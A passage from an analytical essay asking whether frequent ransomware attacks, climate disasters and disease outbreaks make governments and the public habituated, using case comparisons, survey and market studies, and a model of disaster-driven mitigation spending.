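| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Pipeline shut for about five days, fuel shortages, $4.4 million ransom | Led the American news while drivers queued | Executive order, orders to pipeline operators, talks with Putin, the international initiative, the reporting law |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Unpaid hospitals and doctors, data on about 190 million people, roughly $3 billion cost to the owner | National story, revived by Senate questioning | Emergency advances, an investigation, proposed security rules, no statute |
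| Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover, April to September 2025 | About £300 million in profit at one, an estimated £1.9 billion across the economy from the other | National story in Britain for weeks | Loan guarantee, a decision to ban some ransom payments, a security bill already in the works |
| Canvas, April to May 2026 | Outage during exams, data on an unknown number of people | National story in exam season | A committee's request for a briefing, in the first few weeks |

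The entries in the last column appear to shrink, but that doesn't show that governments have become habituated. Testing for habituation requires comparing attacks that did equal harm, and these differ in kind as well as size. The Colonial attack caused shortages that drivers could see and photograph, while Change Healthcare's victims were mostly organisations waiting for money. Congress had also passed the reporting law by 2024, so it had less left to do, and governments have had only part of a year to respond to the Canvas attack. Any decline in attention is unmeasured, because the evidence here consists of descriptions of coverage rather than story counts like those DeLeo and colleagues made for epidemics.

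Colonial and Change Healthcare are the most telling comparison, because the same government faced both attacks and the second was far more costly. The 2022 act would require a company like Change to report an attack, but not to secure its systems. The attack on Change exposed that gap, and Congress left it open. The reason could be habituation, or it could be resistance from hospitals that would have had to pay for the security.

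### Black October

The autumn of 2026 suggests that people had not stopped paying attention to ransomware, although most of the attacks that made journalists' name for it, "Black October", stick were not ransomware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026*, hackers tampered with refrigeration in French supermarkets, setting some of it as high as 50°C and ruining food, and a second wave reached at least nine other countries. Thieves took $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Two serious flaws also turned up in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites.

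Ransomware did rise that month. Excélsior's *Octubre dispara 23% los ciberataques de ransomware* gives counts from the security firm NCC Group of 851 attacks in September and 1,049 in October. But Palmer's (2026) *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* reports that the same firm had counted 1,073 in August, a record for the year. The August record got a headline in a specialist magazine, while October, when freezers warmed, was given a name. One pair of months proves little, but the contrast fits the suggestion that people come to treat a frequent harm as an indicator rather than an event, and that the public notices when something new happens.

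Ordinary ransomware attacks may also be too small to notice. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) describes data from the security firm Black Kite on 7,551 victims between April 2025 and March 2026. Companies with annual sales of $50 million to $100 million made up the largest share of victims of any revenue band, and few such companies are household names. Even the attack that took the University of Mississippi Medical Center's systems offline for nine days in February, forcing it to cancel surgery and imaging appointments, was mainly a regional emergency.

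Governments did react to the autumn attacks. The White House planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff at CISA, with 400 or more to follow, and to reorganise the teams that handle cyber policy. An unnamed official described these plans in *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), published by Townhall, a conservative outlet friendly to the administration. CISA had lost around 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, in 2025, so the new staff would not restore it to its previous size. Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* reports that Japan's government declared a "cyber-security state of emergency", but one magazine article is not enough evidence for such a large claim.

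In December, Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, said members were "feeling the pressure to be responsive". Her examples, in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, were outages that stranded air travellers and cut off banks. On the same day, the transportation secretary told a Senate hearing that a badly configured router had halted the flights. A good part of the pressure therefore came from an accident, and some came from fear of AI agents that can break into computer systems. The cause mattered little to travellers who had slept in airports or, on Bergin's account, to their representatives. Visible disruption still creates political pressure, but ransomware causes that kind of disruption only when it stops something many people are using.

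### Are people tired of breaches?

The popular explanation for the public's muted response is "breach fatigue," the idea that people have received so many letters about stolen data that they have stopped caring. Much of the evidence concerns data breaches in general, and ransomware is only one cause of those.

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a RAND Corporation survey of about 2,000 American adults. About a quarter recalled receiving a breach notice in the past year. Only 11 per cent of those stopped dealing with the company, but 62 per cent accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. That level of acceptance doesn't look much like numbness, but the survey can't show whether people respond less to a fifth notice than to a first, because each person answered only once.

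Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, surveyed 324 internet users and found that weariness was a better predictor than worry about privacy of whether people had stopped trying to protect their data. This is closer to evidence of disaster fatigue as a cause, but the study measured self-reported tiredness at only one point in time and did not link it to the number of breaches.

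Share prices give a cleaner record of how reactions to breaches have changed. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market and treat the difference around an announcement as the effect of the news. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found an average loss of 2.1 per cent within two days across 66 breaches, mostly from the late 1990s. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found a loss of about 0.6 per cent across 79 cases, and the effect soon faded. Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, found a loss of under 0.3 per cent across several hundred breaches.

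These studies used different methods and looked at different kinds of breach, so the decline from one to the next is only suggestive. *The impact of information security breaches* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2011) compared losses within a single sample of 121 breaches between 1995 and 2007, and found them significantly smaller after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This is the closest thing to a measured decline across a series in the research on ransomware and related topics.

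The decline is in what investors expect a breach to cost, though, and they might simply have been right. If early shareholders feared ruin and later ones had seen companies recover, the smaller fall in share prices reflects learning. To call it habituation, one would have to show that breaches cost firms as much as before while investors ignored them. The break in 2001 also coincides with the end of the dot-com boom, during which internet companies' shares had been unusually volatile.

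### A cost of doing business

A less psychological explanation for the muted response is that an industry now turns ransomware attacks into a manageable expense. The victim calls its insurer, which sends a lawyer, a team to rebuild the systems and a negotiator who has dealt with the same gang before. The company restores its files or pays, and most of its customers never hear of the attack.

The economics make this plausible. Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, studied more than 12,000 incidents and put the typical cost below $200,000, or about 0.4 per cent of a firm's annual revenue. Companies can absorb such losses, as shops absorb theft. Cavusoglu and colleagues had earlier found that while victims lost market value, the shares of security vendors gained about 1.4 per cent.

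Insurance prices fit the absorption account. The broker Marsh found that American companies paid 130 per cent more for cyber cover at the end of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers began to insist on basic precautions, such as the second login step that Colonial's old account had lacked. By 2023 prices were falling, although attacks were not, and companies were budgeting for the risk through their premiums.

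Ransom payments have also fallen. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Among clients of Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, the share who paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 25 per cent at the end of 2024. Better backups probably explain much of the decline.

Over the same years the number of known victims climbed. Criminals posted 7,561 organisations on their leak sites in the first nine months of 2026, around 40 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to figures from the insurer Travelers that Stevenson cites. Gangs mostly post victims who refuse to pay, so if more victims refuse, the count rises even when the number of attacks stays the same. The 40 per cent therefore probably overstates the rise in attacks. American data-breach reports fell by 16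 per cent in the first half of 2026, but only 21 states publish the ones they receive. The reporting rule still pending at the White House would resolve some of this uncertainty.

The absorption of losses explains the muted political response to thousands of small attacks better than the response to the few large ones. Insurance cannot undo the harm to a patient whose operation is cancelled. When losses exceeded what firms could bear, governments stepped in with advances to American hospitals and a loan guarantee for a British carmaker. That help was probably right, but it also relieved some of the distress that might otherwise have led to demands for tougher rules.

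Paying a ransom also harms other people because it funds the next attack. In Tech Times' *Instructure Pays ShinyHunters Ransom to Protect 275 Million Canvas Users' Private Data* (2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance warns that such a deal "risks normalizing payment as a viable incident response strategy". This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, except that firms know the FBI advises against paying.

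### Did the pressure build anyway?

Payment bans are the best evidence that repeated ransomware attacks still move governments. North Carolina forbade its public bodies to pay ransoms in late 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. In January 2025 the British government proposed a ban covering the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure, and in July it said it would go ahead. The proposal followed a run of attacks less serious than the one on Colonial Pipeline. Among them was a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, which forced doctors to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. None of these attacks alone explains the timing, and the proposal came before the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover. Australia took a milder course and has required larger businesses to report ransom payments since May 2025.

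These measures are slower and narrower than what Washington did in the summer of 2021. The American state bans leave private companies free to pay, and the British plan mostly does too. Part of the reason is disagreement over whether victims should ever pay. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told Higher Ed Dive that he usually agrees with the FBI that they shouldn't, but would make an exception when an attack could cause physical harm, as at a hospital. A ban with that exception steers gangs towards hospitals, but a ban without it may lead to patients' deaths in the first months. More attacks may put more pressure on governments, but they don't resolve this dilemma.

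Ransomware attacks did not put the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on the agenda, though they may have made some Western governments more willing to keep negotiating. Russia had pushed for the treaty, and the General Assembly voted to begin work on it in December 2019, well before the Colonial Pipeline attack. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi the following October. It commits parties to criminalize certain computer offenses and share electronic evidence, and it takes effect once 40 states have ratified it.

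The convention would also probably do little about ransomware. The obstacle since 2021 has been that many gangs work from Russia, which does not extradite its own citizens and would not have to under the convention. Human-rights groups and technology companies object that governments could use the convention's evidence-sharing powers against critics. The United States, which led the response to ransomware in 2021, did not sign in Hanoi.

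## Do more frequent climate disasters bring more action or less?

Governments and insurers have kept records of floods, storms and heatwaves for decades, so researchers can compare hundreds of disasters across dozens of countries. Such comparisons are harder for ransomware, which has a short history and an unknown number of victims. Many kinds of extreme weather are becoming more frequent or more intense as the planet warms. If people get used to these disasters, they may put less pressure on governments to act just as the disasters begin to do more harm.

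Governments can respond to climate disasters through mitigation or adaptation. Mitigation means cutting the greenhouse-gas emissions that warm the planet. Adaptation means preparing for the weather that follows, for example with levees, warning systems or storm shelters. A town that floods every few years has a good reason to adapt but little reason to mitigate on its own, because its emissions make almost no difference to its floods.

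### Fewer searches for hurricanes

People look up hurricanes on Google less than they did before COVID-19, according to a 2026 study, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*. The researchers used Google Trends to track interest over a year in 18 storms: six from before the pandemic, six from during it and six from after it. Interest was significantly lower for both later groups. The researchers attribute the drop to political polarisation and the mass of information and misinformation that came with the pandemic, which they think have made it harder for a disaster to draw attention and for campaigners to explain what it means.

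Habituation could also explain the drop, but comparing three periods cannot isolate it, because it depends on how many hurricanes people have already been through. Habituation should make interest fall gradually, and fastest in places that storms often hit, such as Florida and Louisiana. A drop that starts with the pandemic fits crowding out better, since a hurricane in 2020 competed with the virus for attention. But crowding out doesn't explain as well why interest stayed low afterwards.

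Part of the fall may come from how Google Trends measures interest. It reports a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches for it. During the pandemic, people searched for so much news about the virus that a hurricane's share could have fallen even if as many people as ever looked it up. Since then, some people have started asking chatbots instead of searching.

Polarisation would produce a different pattern. If one party's supporters had come to distrust news about storms, searches should have fallen most in the states where that party is strong. Google Trends gives figures for each state, so this would be easy to check.

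The later storms may have been weaker, but severity is not an obvious explanation either. On Twitter in the 2010s, a category 5 hurricane drew about 4.6 times as much attention as a category 1 hurricane that killed as many people and did as much damage. With only six storms in a group, one or two very severe ones can determine the average, and Harvey, Irma and Maria all came in 2017. But later years also had severe storms, including Ian, which killed about 150 people in 2022, and Helene, which killed about 250 in 2024.

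### Opinion moves a little, for a while

Most studies find that extreme weather makes people somewhat more worried about climate change. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) reviews several of them. Floods strengthened belief in climate change in Germany, and floods and heatwaves led people in England and Wales to see it as a greater risk. Across Europe, people in regions with more extreme weather were more concerned about the environment and voted more for Green parties, though the size of the effect depended on the local economy.

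Local weather usually has a small effect on beliefs about climate change. In 2012 the political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin reported that when local temperatures were three degrees Fahrenheit above normal, Americans became about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on that question is many times larger.

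The effects of extreme weather on public opinion fade quickly. David Konisky and colleagues, who matched American opinion surveys with records of storms, floods and heat, found in 2016 that recent extreme weather modestly raised concern about climate change, but that people's experience of it over longer periods had no effect. This fading isn't in itself habituation, since the effect of a first flood would wear off in the same way.

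Support for climate policies may depend more on what people think caused extreme weather than on whether they suffered from it. In 2025 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues combined survey answers from about 72,000 people in 68 countries with estimates of how many people extreme weather had affected in each place. Exposure to most types of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but people who linked extreme weather to climate change supported the policies more. The survey can't show which came first, since someone who already wants a carbon tax will be more likely to blame a flood on climate change. If attribution does drive support, repeated disasters will add little support unless people link them to climate change.

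Politicians respond unevenly. One study that Galanis and colleagues review found that unusual local weather made members of the US Congress more likely to vote for pro-environment positions. Another looked at what European parties said after severe weather and found that only the Greens gave more attention to the environment, and only briefly.

### Buying insurance and letting it lapse

Flood insurance purchases can be better evidence of what people believe than survey answers, because insurance costs money. American home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners who want cover have to buy a separate policy each year through a federal programme. Because the government charges nearly the same before and after a flood, a rise in purchases afterwards suggests that people have come to think another flood is more likely.

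Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, combined records of flood insurance policies with 643 floods that US presidents had declared disasters. Insurance purchases in flooded communities rose by as much as 9 per cent and then declined steadily. The increase was no longer detectable nine years after a flood.

Some communities flooded more than once during the study, and purchases rose and declined the same way each time. This is good evidence against habituation, which should have made each rise smaller than the last. Ordinary learning should have had the same effect, because most American communities have flood records going back decades, and one more flood adds very little to what residents could already look up about their risk. Instead, residents behaved as if they had forgotten the earlier floods. Costly floods raised purchases no more than less costly ones.

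Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, found that insurance adoption rose 7 per cent in the year after a declared flood disaster, with no effect after five years. The rise was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before.

People can react to a flood without being flooded themselves. Local television stations carried about three times as many flood stories when a declared disaster struck somewhere in their area. In Gallagher's data, homeowners there who had stayed dry also bought more insurance, and the increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities. This fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that only a harmless near miss makes people less careful, since these homeowners had seen their neighbours' ruined houses on television.

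Population turnover may also contribute to the decline, because newcomers may know nothing about the last flood. Insurance fell back to its usual level faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. Some residents also let their policies lapse. *Policy tenure under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2012) reports that the median new policy lasted between two and four years. A community can therefore become less cautious without anyone in it becoming numb to floods. Gallagher suggests that insurers could sell multi-year policies or renew them automatically, so that people keep the cover they buy soon after a flood.

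### Do governments act?

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) asked whether countries that suffer more disasters improve their policies more. They tested whether repeated disasters add up until governments change course, or instead keep officials too busy with recovery to work on prevention.

The researchers used reports that 85 governments sent to the United Nations under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 agreement on reducing disaster risk. Officials graded their own country from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers compared grades from 2007 to 2011 with those from 2011 to 2015, and related the change to disasters in the earlier period. They measured each country's disasters against its own past average, because a flood that is routine in Bangladesh might be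 a shock in Sweden.

Grades improved in 63 of the 85 countries, but countries with more or worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their usual level, and Japan's came largely from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan reported none.

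Officials graded their own governments, and in most areas the average change was around a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, so random variation in the grades could easily hide a modest effect of disasters. Some governments may also have acted before the reporting began. The study covers earthquakes and epidemics as well as floods and storms.

Wanner (2020), in *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance under the Hyogo Framework*, reached a different answer from the same reports. Wanner compared each round of reports with the next, used a different statistical model, and found that several measures of the frequency and severity of disasters were associated with changes in policy. When two reasonable methods give different results on the same data, the effect is probably small or inconsistent. Wanner also mentions earlier work on a "normalization bias", in which frequent minor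 events reassure people who were not victims.

Cities might respond more readily than national governments, since their leaders are closer to the people affected. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 steps that cities said they had taken to adapt. In a simple comparison, cities in regions with more disasters did more to prepare for the kind they had just suffered. That link disappeared once the researchers accounted for city size and political conditions. Only recent disasters seemed to prompt action, and the number of people killed made little difference. Large economic losses led to more preparation, but only in politically stable countries that appoint officials on merit.

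The more disasters a region had, the less its cities did about other kinds of hazard, and this was one effect of frequency that remained after the adjustments. A city that floods repeatedly may build flood defences but neglect the risk of a heatwave. Its leaders still take floods seriously, but each flood may make them think less about other disasters that could come next.

#### Two routes to a levee

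*Local adaptation policy responses to extreme weather events* (Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray, 2020) examines 15 American disasters to find combinations of circumstances shared by the communities that acted. Rosbach, in *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy*, describes two such combinations. Both required a disaster that killed many people or received a presidential disaster declaration. The combination also included concentrated media coverage in Democratic-leaning communities, and previous experience of other uncommon weather in Republican-leaning ones.

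In those Republican-leaning communities, an earlier disaster seems to have helped prompt action after a later one. People there often avoided the subject of climate change but still built tornado shelters because they didn't want anyone else to die. This is some evidence that the effects of disasters accumulate, though it comes from a handful of places. The researchers did not look at communities without a disaster, which might have built shelters anyway.

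None of the 15 communities responded by trying to cut emissions. Galanis and colleagues cite similar results at the national level, including a study by Sam Rowan that found no statistically significant link between climate disasters and mitigation policy. The national results need explaining, while the local one isn't surprising, because a town council can protect its own residents from the next tornado but can't do much about the climate.

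Time pressure may be part of the explanation. In a summary of research on New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Surminski reports that the emergency forced officials to fall back on plans and resources they already had. This fits Kingdon's point about ready proposals, but it has a drawback, because officials have the least time to think when voters most want action. New York considered a wider range of measures only as the storm receded.

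### When a disaster uses up the money

Galanis and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why a disaster might make people more worried about the climate and yet lead to less mitigation. In their model, a government wants voters to re-elect it, and voters care about what they can consume now and later. After a disaster, the government divides what the country has produced between consumption, mitigation and rebuilding:

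C = Y(1 − δD) − m − r

C is consumption and Y is normal output. D is 1 if a disaster has struck and 0 otherwise, and δ is the share of output that the disaster destroys. The government chooses how much to spend on mitigation, m, and rebuilding, r. Rebuilding raises future output, and mitigation makes future disasters less likely.

Voters cannot observe the true danger, so they estimate it partly from what has just happened:

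Ĥ = ρH − αm + ψD + θψ(D − E[D])

Ĥ is the danger voters expect in the next period and H is the danger now, of which a share ρ persists. Each unit of mitigation reduces the danger by α. A disaster raises it by ψ, because it is a sign that conditions have worsened. The last term represents overreaction. E[D] is how likely people had thought a disaster was, so D − E[D] measures their surprise, and θ is how strongly surprise distorts their judgement. In this model, a disaster always raises the danger voters perceive, by a total of (1 + θ)ψ.

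The government spends on mitigation up to the point where one more unit costs voters as much as it benefits them:

u′(C) = β × α × p′(Ĥ) × M

The left side is the value voters place on the consumption they would give up for one more unit of mitigation. On the right side, α × p′(Ĥ) is how much voters think that unit lowers the chance of a disaster, M is how much they value the reduction, and β is how much weight politicians give to the future.

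A disaster makes a country poorer, so voters sacrifice more when they fund mitigation. Suppose a country produces 100 units, spends 33 on mitigation and rebuilding, and consumes 67. Under a common assumption, the value of one more unit of consumption is inversely proportional to total consumption. If a disaster destroys 3 units and other spending stays the same, consumption falls to 64, and the consumption voters give up for each unit of mitigation becomes about 5 per cent more valuable to them. The increase is about 22 per cent for a loss of 12 units and about 56 per cent for a loss of 24, so it grows faster than the damage.

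The effect on the right side is less certain. The chance of a disaster may climb more steeply as conditions worsen, so that each unit of mitigation prevents more. But voters who dislike uncertainty value protection most while disaster still seems unlikely. Cutting a 2 per cent chance to 1 per cent reassures them far more than cutting 42 per cent to 41. In the model, M therefore falls as disasters seem more likely, so additional alarm can eventually make mitigation less attractive.

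### Does severity matter?

In the model, a disaster that does twice the damage roughly doubles both the benefit of preventing the next one and the strain on the budget, so to a first approximation severity doesn't determine which is larger. Severity matters through smaller, second-order effects, because as damage increases the strain grows faster and the benefit levels off. A moderate disaster could therefore raise mitigation and a very severe one lower it, but only in a country where the benefit and the strain are finely balanced.

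Even that result is guaranteed only if big disasters are barely more alarming than small ones. In the simplest version, the guarantee holds only if a disaster that destroys 10 per cent of output shifts beliefs by at most about 5 per cent more than one that destroys 5 per cent. It also doesn't account for how the government would rearrange the rest of its spending. In the paper's own opinion data, concern about global warming rose more in countries that suffered greater damage, so people probably do find big disasters noticeably more alarming. Galanis and colleagues reply that legislation still fell where damage was greatest, which suggests to them that the strain on resources outweighed the added concern.

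Some evidence comes from eight storms that struck western Europe within 35 days in early 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more weather disasters that year than usual. Over the next decade, they each passed on average 0.3 fewer mitigation laws than twelve other western European countries, a large gap given that the average for all the countries was only about 0.3.

Galanis and colleagues rightly present this as an illustration rather than a test. Only four countries had an extreme year, and the storms also did great damage in Britain and Germany, which are in the comparison group. More seriously, the count includes no mitigation laws in the four countries until 1997, although Finland and the Netherlands introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and Denmark did so in 1992, among the first countries to have them. Omitting those taxes may have reversed the result of the comparison.

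Another weakness of the model is that its government cannot borrow. A rich country that loses 3 per cent of its output can usually spread the cost over many years. Some mitigation, such as a carbon tax, also raises money and could look more attractive to a government short of funds. Galanis and colleagues suggest, though only informally, that officials run out of attention as well as money. This would apply even where borrowing is cheap, and it fits what happened in New York.

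### What happens when disasters keep coming?

In the model, concern fades and wealth recovers after a disaster, but not necessarily at the same speed. If concern fades faster, mitigation can rise at first and then fall below normal for years. In the paper's calibrated example, lost wealth outweighs concern from the start, and mitigation reaches its lowest point about eight years after the disaster.

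Suppose, using invented numbers, that concern after a disaster adds 2 units to mitigation and this effect shrinks by 30 per cent a year, while the shortage of resources subtracts 1 unit and this effect shrinks by 10 per cent a year. After a single disaster, mitigation is above normal for three years and below it from then on. If an identical disaster strikes every year and the effects simply add up, mitigation stays above normal for nine years and drops below it at the tenth disaster. Voters are as alarmed by the tenth disaster as by the first, but the country is still paying for several earlier ones. The paper considers only one isolated disaster, so adding up the effects is an extrapolation, but it suggests that frequent disasters could bring more action at first and less later.

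In the Galanis model, people react as strongly as ever, but the government spends the money elsewhere. Judged by legislation alone, this could look like habituation. Researchers could tell the two apart by measuring concern and budgets separately after each disaster. They could also study places that saw a disaster on the news but lost nothing. If resources are the constraint, these places should do more than those the disaster hit, because they share the concern but have no damage to pay for. If people have become habituated, these places should do very little.

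One part of the model resembles habituation. Overreaction depends on surprise, so people who thought a disaster had an even chance of happening will overreact about half as much as people who thought it almost impossible. This is like the moving baseline that Moore and colleagues found for temperature. But in the model, a year without a disaster also surprises people who expected one, and makes them feel safer than they should. The difference in concern between a year with a disaster and a year without one stays the same, however common disasters become.

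The evidence that disasters limit action by using up resources is mixed. Countries with unusually high economic losses reported slightly less progress in the UN data, but Nohrstedt and colleagues caution that their results do not show that relief and rebuilding were the reason. In their study of cities, high losses led to more preparation in stable, well-run countries, which are also the countries best able to pay for both rebuilding and preparation.

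Galanis and colleagues recommend disaster insurance and relief funds arranged in advance, climate budgets that ministers can't spend on repairs, and rules requiring low-carbon rebuilding. These measures would help a country that is alarmed but short of money, but would do little for one that is no longer alarmed.

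## Why do outbreaks lead to alarm and then neglect?

Public health officials describe their funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, a phrase that Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, helped to spread after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. During an outbreak, governments fund laboratories, vaccines and disease surveillance. When it ends, they move on to other things, and the laboratories are short of staff when the next outbreak begins.

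The cycle of panic and neglect differs from habituation because, like Downs's cycle, it requires only that each alarm wears off. Outbreaks are useful for distinguishing panic and neglect from habituation because the World Health Organization (WHO) formally declares the most serious ones international emergencies, and it has done so more than once for both Ebola and mpox.

### Emergency money and ordinary budgets

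The United States pays for emergencies and routine preparedness separately, so the cycle is easy to see in its budgets. The budget for a federal programme that helps hospitals prepare for disasters fell from $515 million in 2004 to $255 million in 2014, the year a man with Ebola died in a Dallas hospital and two of his nurses caught the disease. That December, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola. The programme's ordinary budget stayed at $255 million until 2017 and had reached only about $276 million when COVID-19 arrived.

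Around $1 billion of the Ebola money went to help poorer countries detect outbreaks. The funding was temporary, and early in 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prepared to cut this work from 49 countries to 10. In May, on the day the Democratic Republic of Congo announced a new Ebola outbreak, the White House asked Congress to cancel $252 million of unspent Ebola funds. It later withdrew the request.

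COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress spent trillions of dollars on the response. By 2023 funding for the hospital programme had risen to $305 million, and the main preparedness grant to state and local health departments had risen from $675 million to $735 million. These increases of roughly 10 per cent were smaller than inflation over those three years, so both programmes could buy less than before the pandemic.

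Foreign aid for health security rose and fell by much more. The US Agency for International Development had $100 million for global health security in 2020, $900 million in 2023 and $700 million in 2024. The next administration closed the agency in 2025. In 2021, a panel set up by the G20 governments estimated that the world needed to spend an extra $15 billion a year on preparing for pandemics. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund in 2022, partly in response, and the fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

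Ordinary budgets are better evidence of neglect than the fall in spending from its peak, since nobody needs to keep buying vaccines at the rate of 2021. Those budgets barely rose after two outbreaks, although both had shown that hospitals and health departments weren't ready.

Successful prevention can also look like waste. The 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out milder than experts had feared, and European parliamentarians accused the WHO of overreacting. If a government prepares well and the outbreak stays small, it will have little to show voters for the money.

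### The WHO's list

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries and possibly need a coordinated response. A declaration doesn't itself provide money or require anyone to act, so its main use is to get attention.

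| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu (H1N1) | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force more than eleven years later |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox, a new strain in central Africa | August 2024 | September 2025 |
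| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and neighbours | May 2026 | Still in force in late November 2026 |

The polio emergency is the clearest case of an alarm becoming routine. The committee has renewed it every few months since 2014, and it now works as a legal status that supports the eradication campaign.

### Was the second alarm quieter?

The WHO took longer to declare the second Ebola emergency than the first. Guinea reported an outbreak in March 2014, and the WHO declared an emergency that August, after more than 900 deaths. When Congo reported an outbreak in August 2018, the WHO took eleven and a half months to declare an emergency, by which time more than 1,600 people had died. The WHO's expert committee had three times advised against declaring one.

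The committee had good reasons to wait in 2018 and 2019. The virus had stayed almost entirely within one country, and health workers had an effective vaccine for the first time. The committee also feared that neighbouring countries would close their borders in response to a declaration.

The WHO declared the third Ebola emergency faster than the first two. Hindustan Times' *Global lessons from Ebola emergency* (2026) recounts that a nurse in Ituri, a province of eastern Congo, fell ill on 24 April 2026 and that laboratories confirmed Ebola three weeks later. The WHO declared an emergency on 17 May, within days of the confirmation. If officials had been growing used to Ebola, they would probably have taken longer than in the earlier emergencies.

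Funding for Ebola hasn't declined steadily either. In 2019 the WHO had received less than half of the $98 million it needed for February to July, but a week after the emergency declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million. In 2026 governments and agencies promised about $499 million within nine days, according to Channels TV's *Africa Secures $498.8m Ebola Response Pledges* (2026). Zawya's *African Leaders Mobilise Funding and Regional Response as Ebola Outbreak Escalates* (2026) says the total mixed new money with repurposed funds and gifts in kind. Officials still had to work out how much was new.

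Pledges had reached about $2.9 billion by September, but two-thirds of the money had not arrived by early November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed*. (Africa CDC is the African Union's public health agency.) The health economist Karen Grépin found that in the first emergency, donors had pledged $2.89 billion by the end of 2014 and paid about $1.09 billion of it.

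Prices have risen by more than a third since 2014, so the 2026 pledges were worth less than the same sum would have been then. But the West African epidemic had about 20,000 cases by the end of 2014, including suspected ones, while Congo had about 10,000 confirmed cases when Africa CDC gave its warning. Donors promised at least as much per case the third time as the first, and they were about as slow to pay.

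António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in August that international attention and resources were lagging behind the Ebola outbreak. The UN's $2.13 billion plan was then 48 per cent funded, mostly by the United States, according to Africanews' *UN chief says additional $1.1 billion urgently needed to fight Ebola outbreak* (2026). By 1 December Congo had counted 12,484 confirmed cases and 6,162 deaths, according to WAM's *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic, with more than 11,000 deaths, has killed more people.

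News coverage is harder to compare. DeLeo and colleagues found that the 2014 epidemic raised the number of *New York Times* stories, while other Ebola outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 had no detectable effect, although together they infected more than 5,000 people. Those other outbreaks came both before 2014 and after it, in 2018 to 2020, so we can't tell from this result whether coverage faded after 2014. Ebola outbreaks began in 1976, and most of those before 2014 got little American coverage. The 2014 epidemic was far larger, and a few people caught the disease in the United States and Europe.

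The two mpox emergencies suggest a similar conclusion about aid. In May 2022 Britain reported the first cases of an outbreak that soon reached dozens of countries, and the WHO declared an emergency eleven weeks later, against the advice of most of its committee. Wealthy countries bought vaccine for their own residents, and Africa got almost none. The second emergency, in 2024, involved a strain that had been spreading in eastern Congo for most of a year. This time the committee was unanimous, the United States promised at least $500 million, and Congo received its first vaccine deliveries. A simple count of news stories is a poor way to compare attention to the two emergencies, because the WHO renamed monkeypox as mpox between them and the first mostly affected Europe and the Americas.

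### Ready for the wrong virus

The world did prepare for Ebola after 2014. Prospect's *Ebola's return is a warning the world should not ignore* (2026) describes better contact tracing and the vaccination of everyone around each patient, which helped contain later outbreaks quickly. But the vaccine was for the Zaire strain, and the 2026 outbreak is of a rarer strain, Bundibugyo, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. The provincial laboratory could test only for Zaire, so samples had to be sent 1,500 kilometres to Kinshasa. Officials now believe the virus had been spreading since February.

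Bundibugyo had already caused an outbreak in eastern Congo in 2012, so the gap was foreseeable. Cities that had just flooded made the same mistake when they prepared for the next flood and did less about other hazards. In both cases, attention went to the last disaster rather than to the whole class of disasters.

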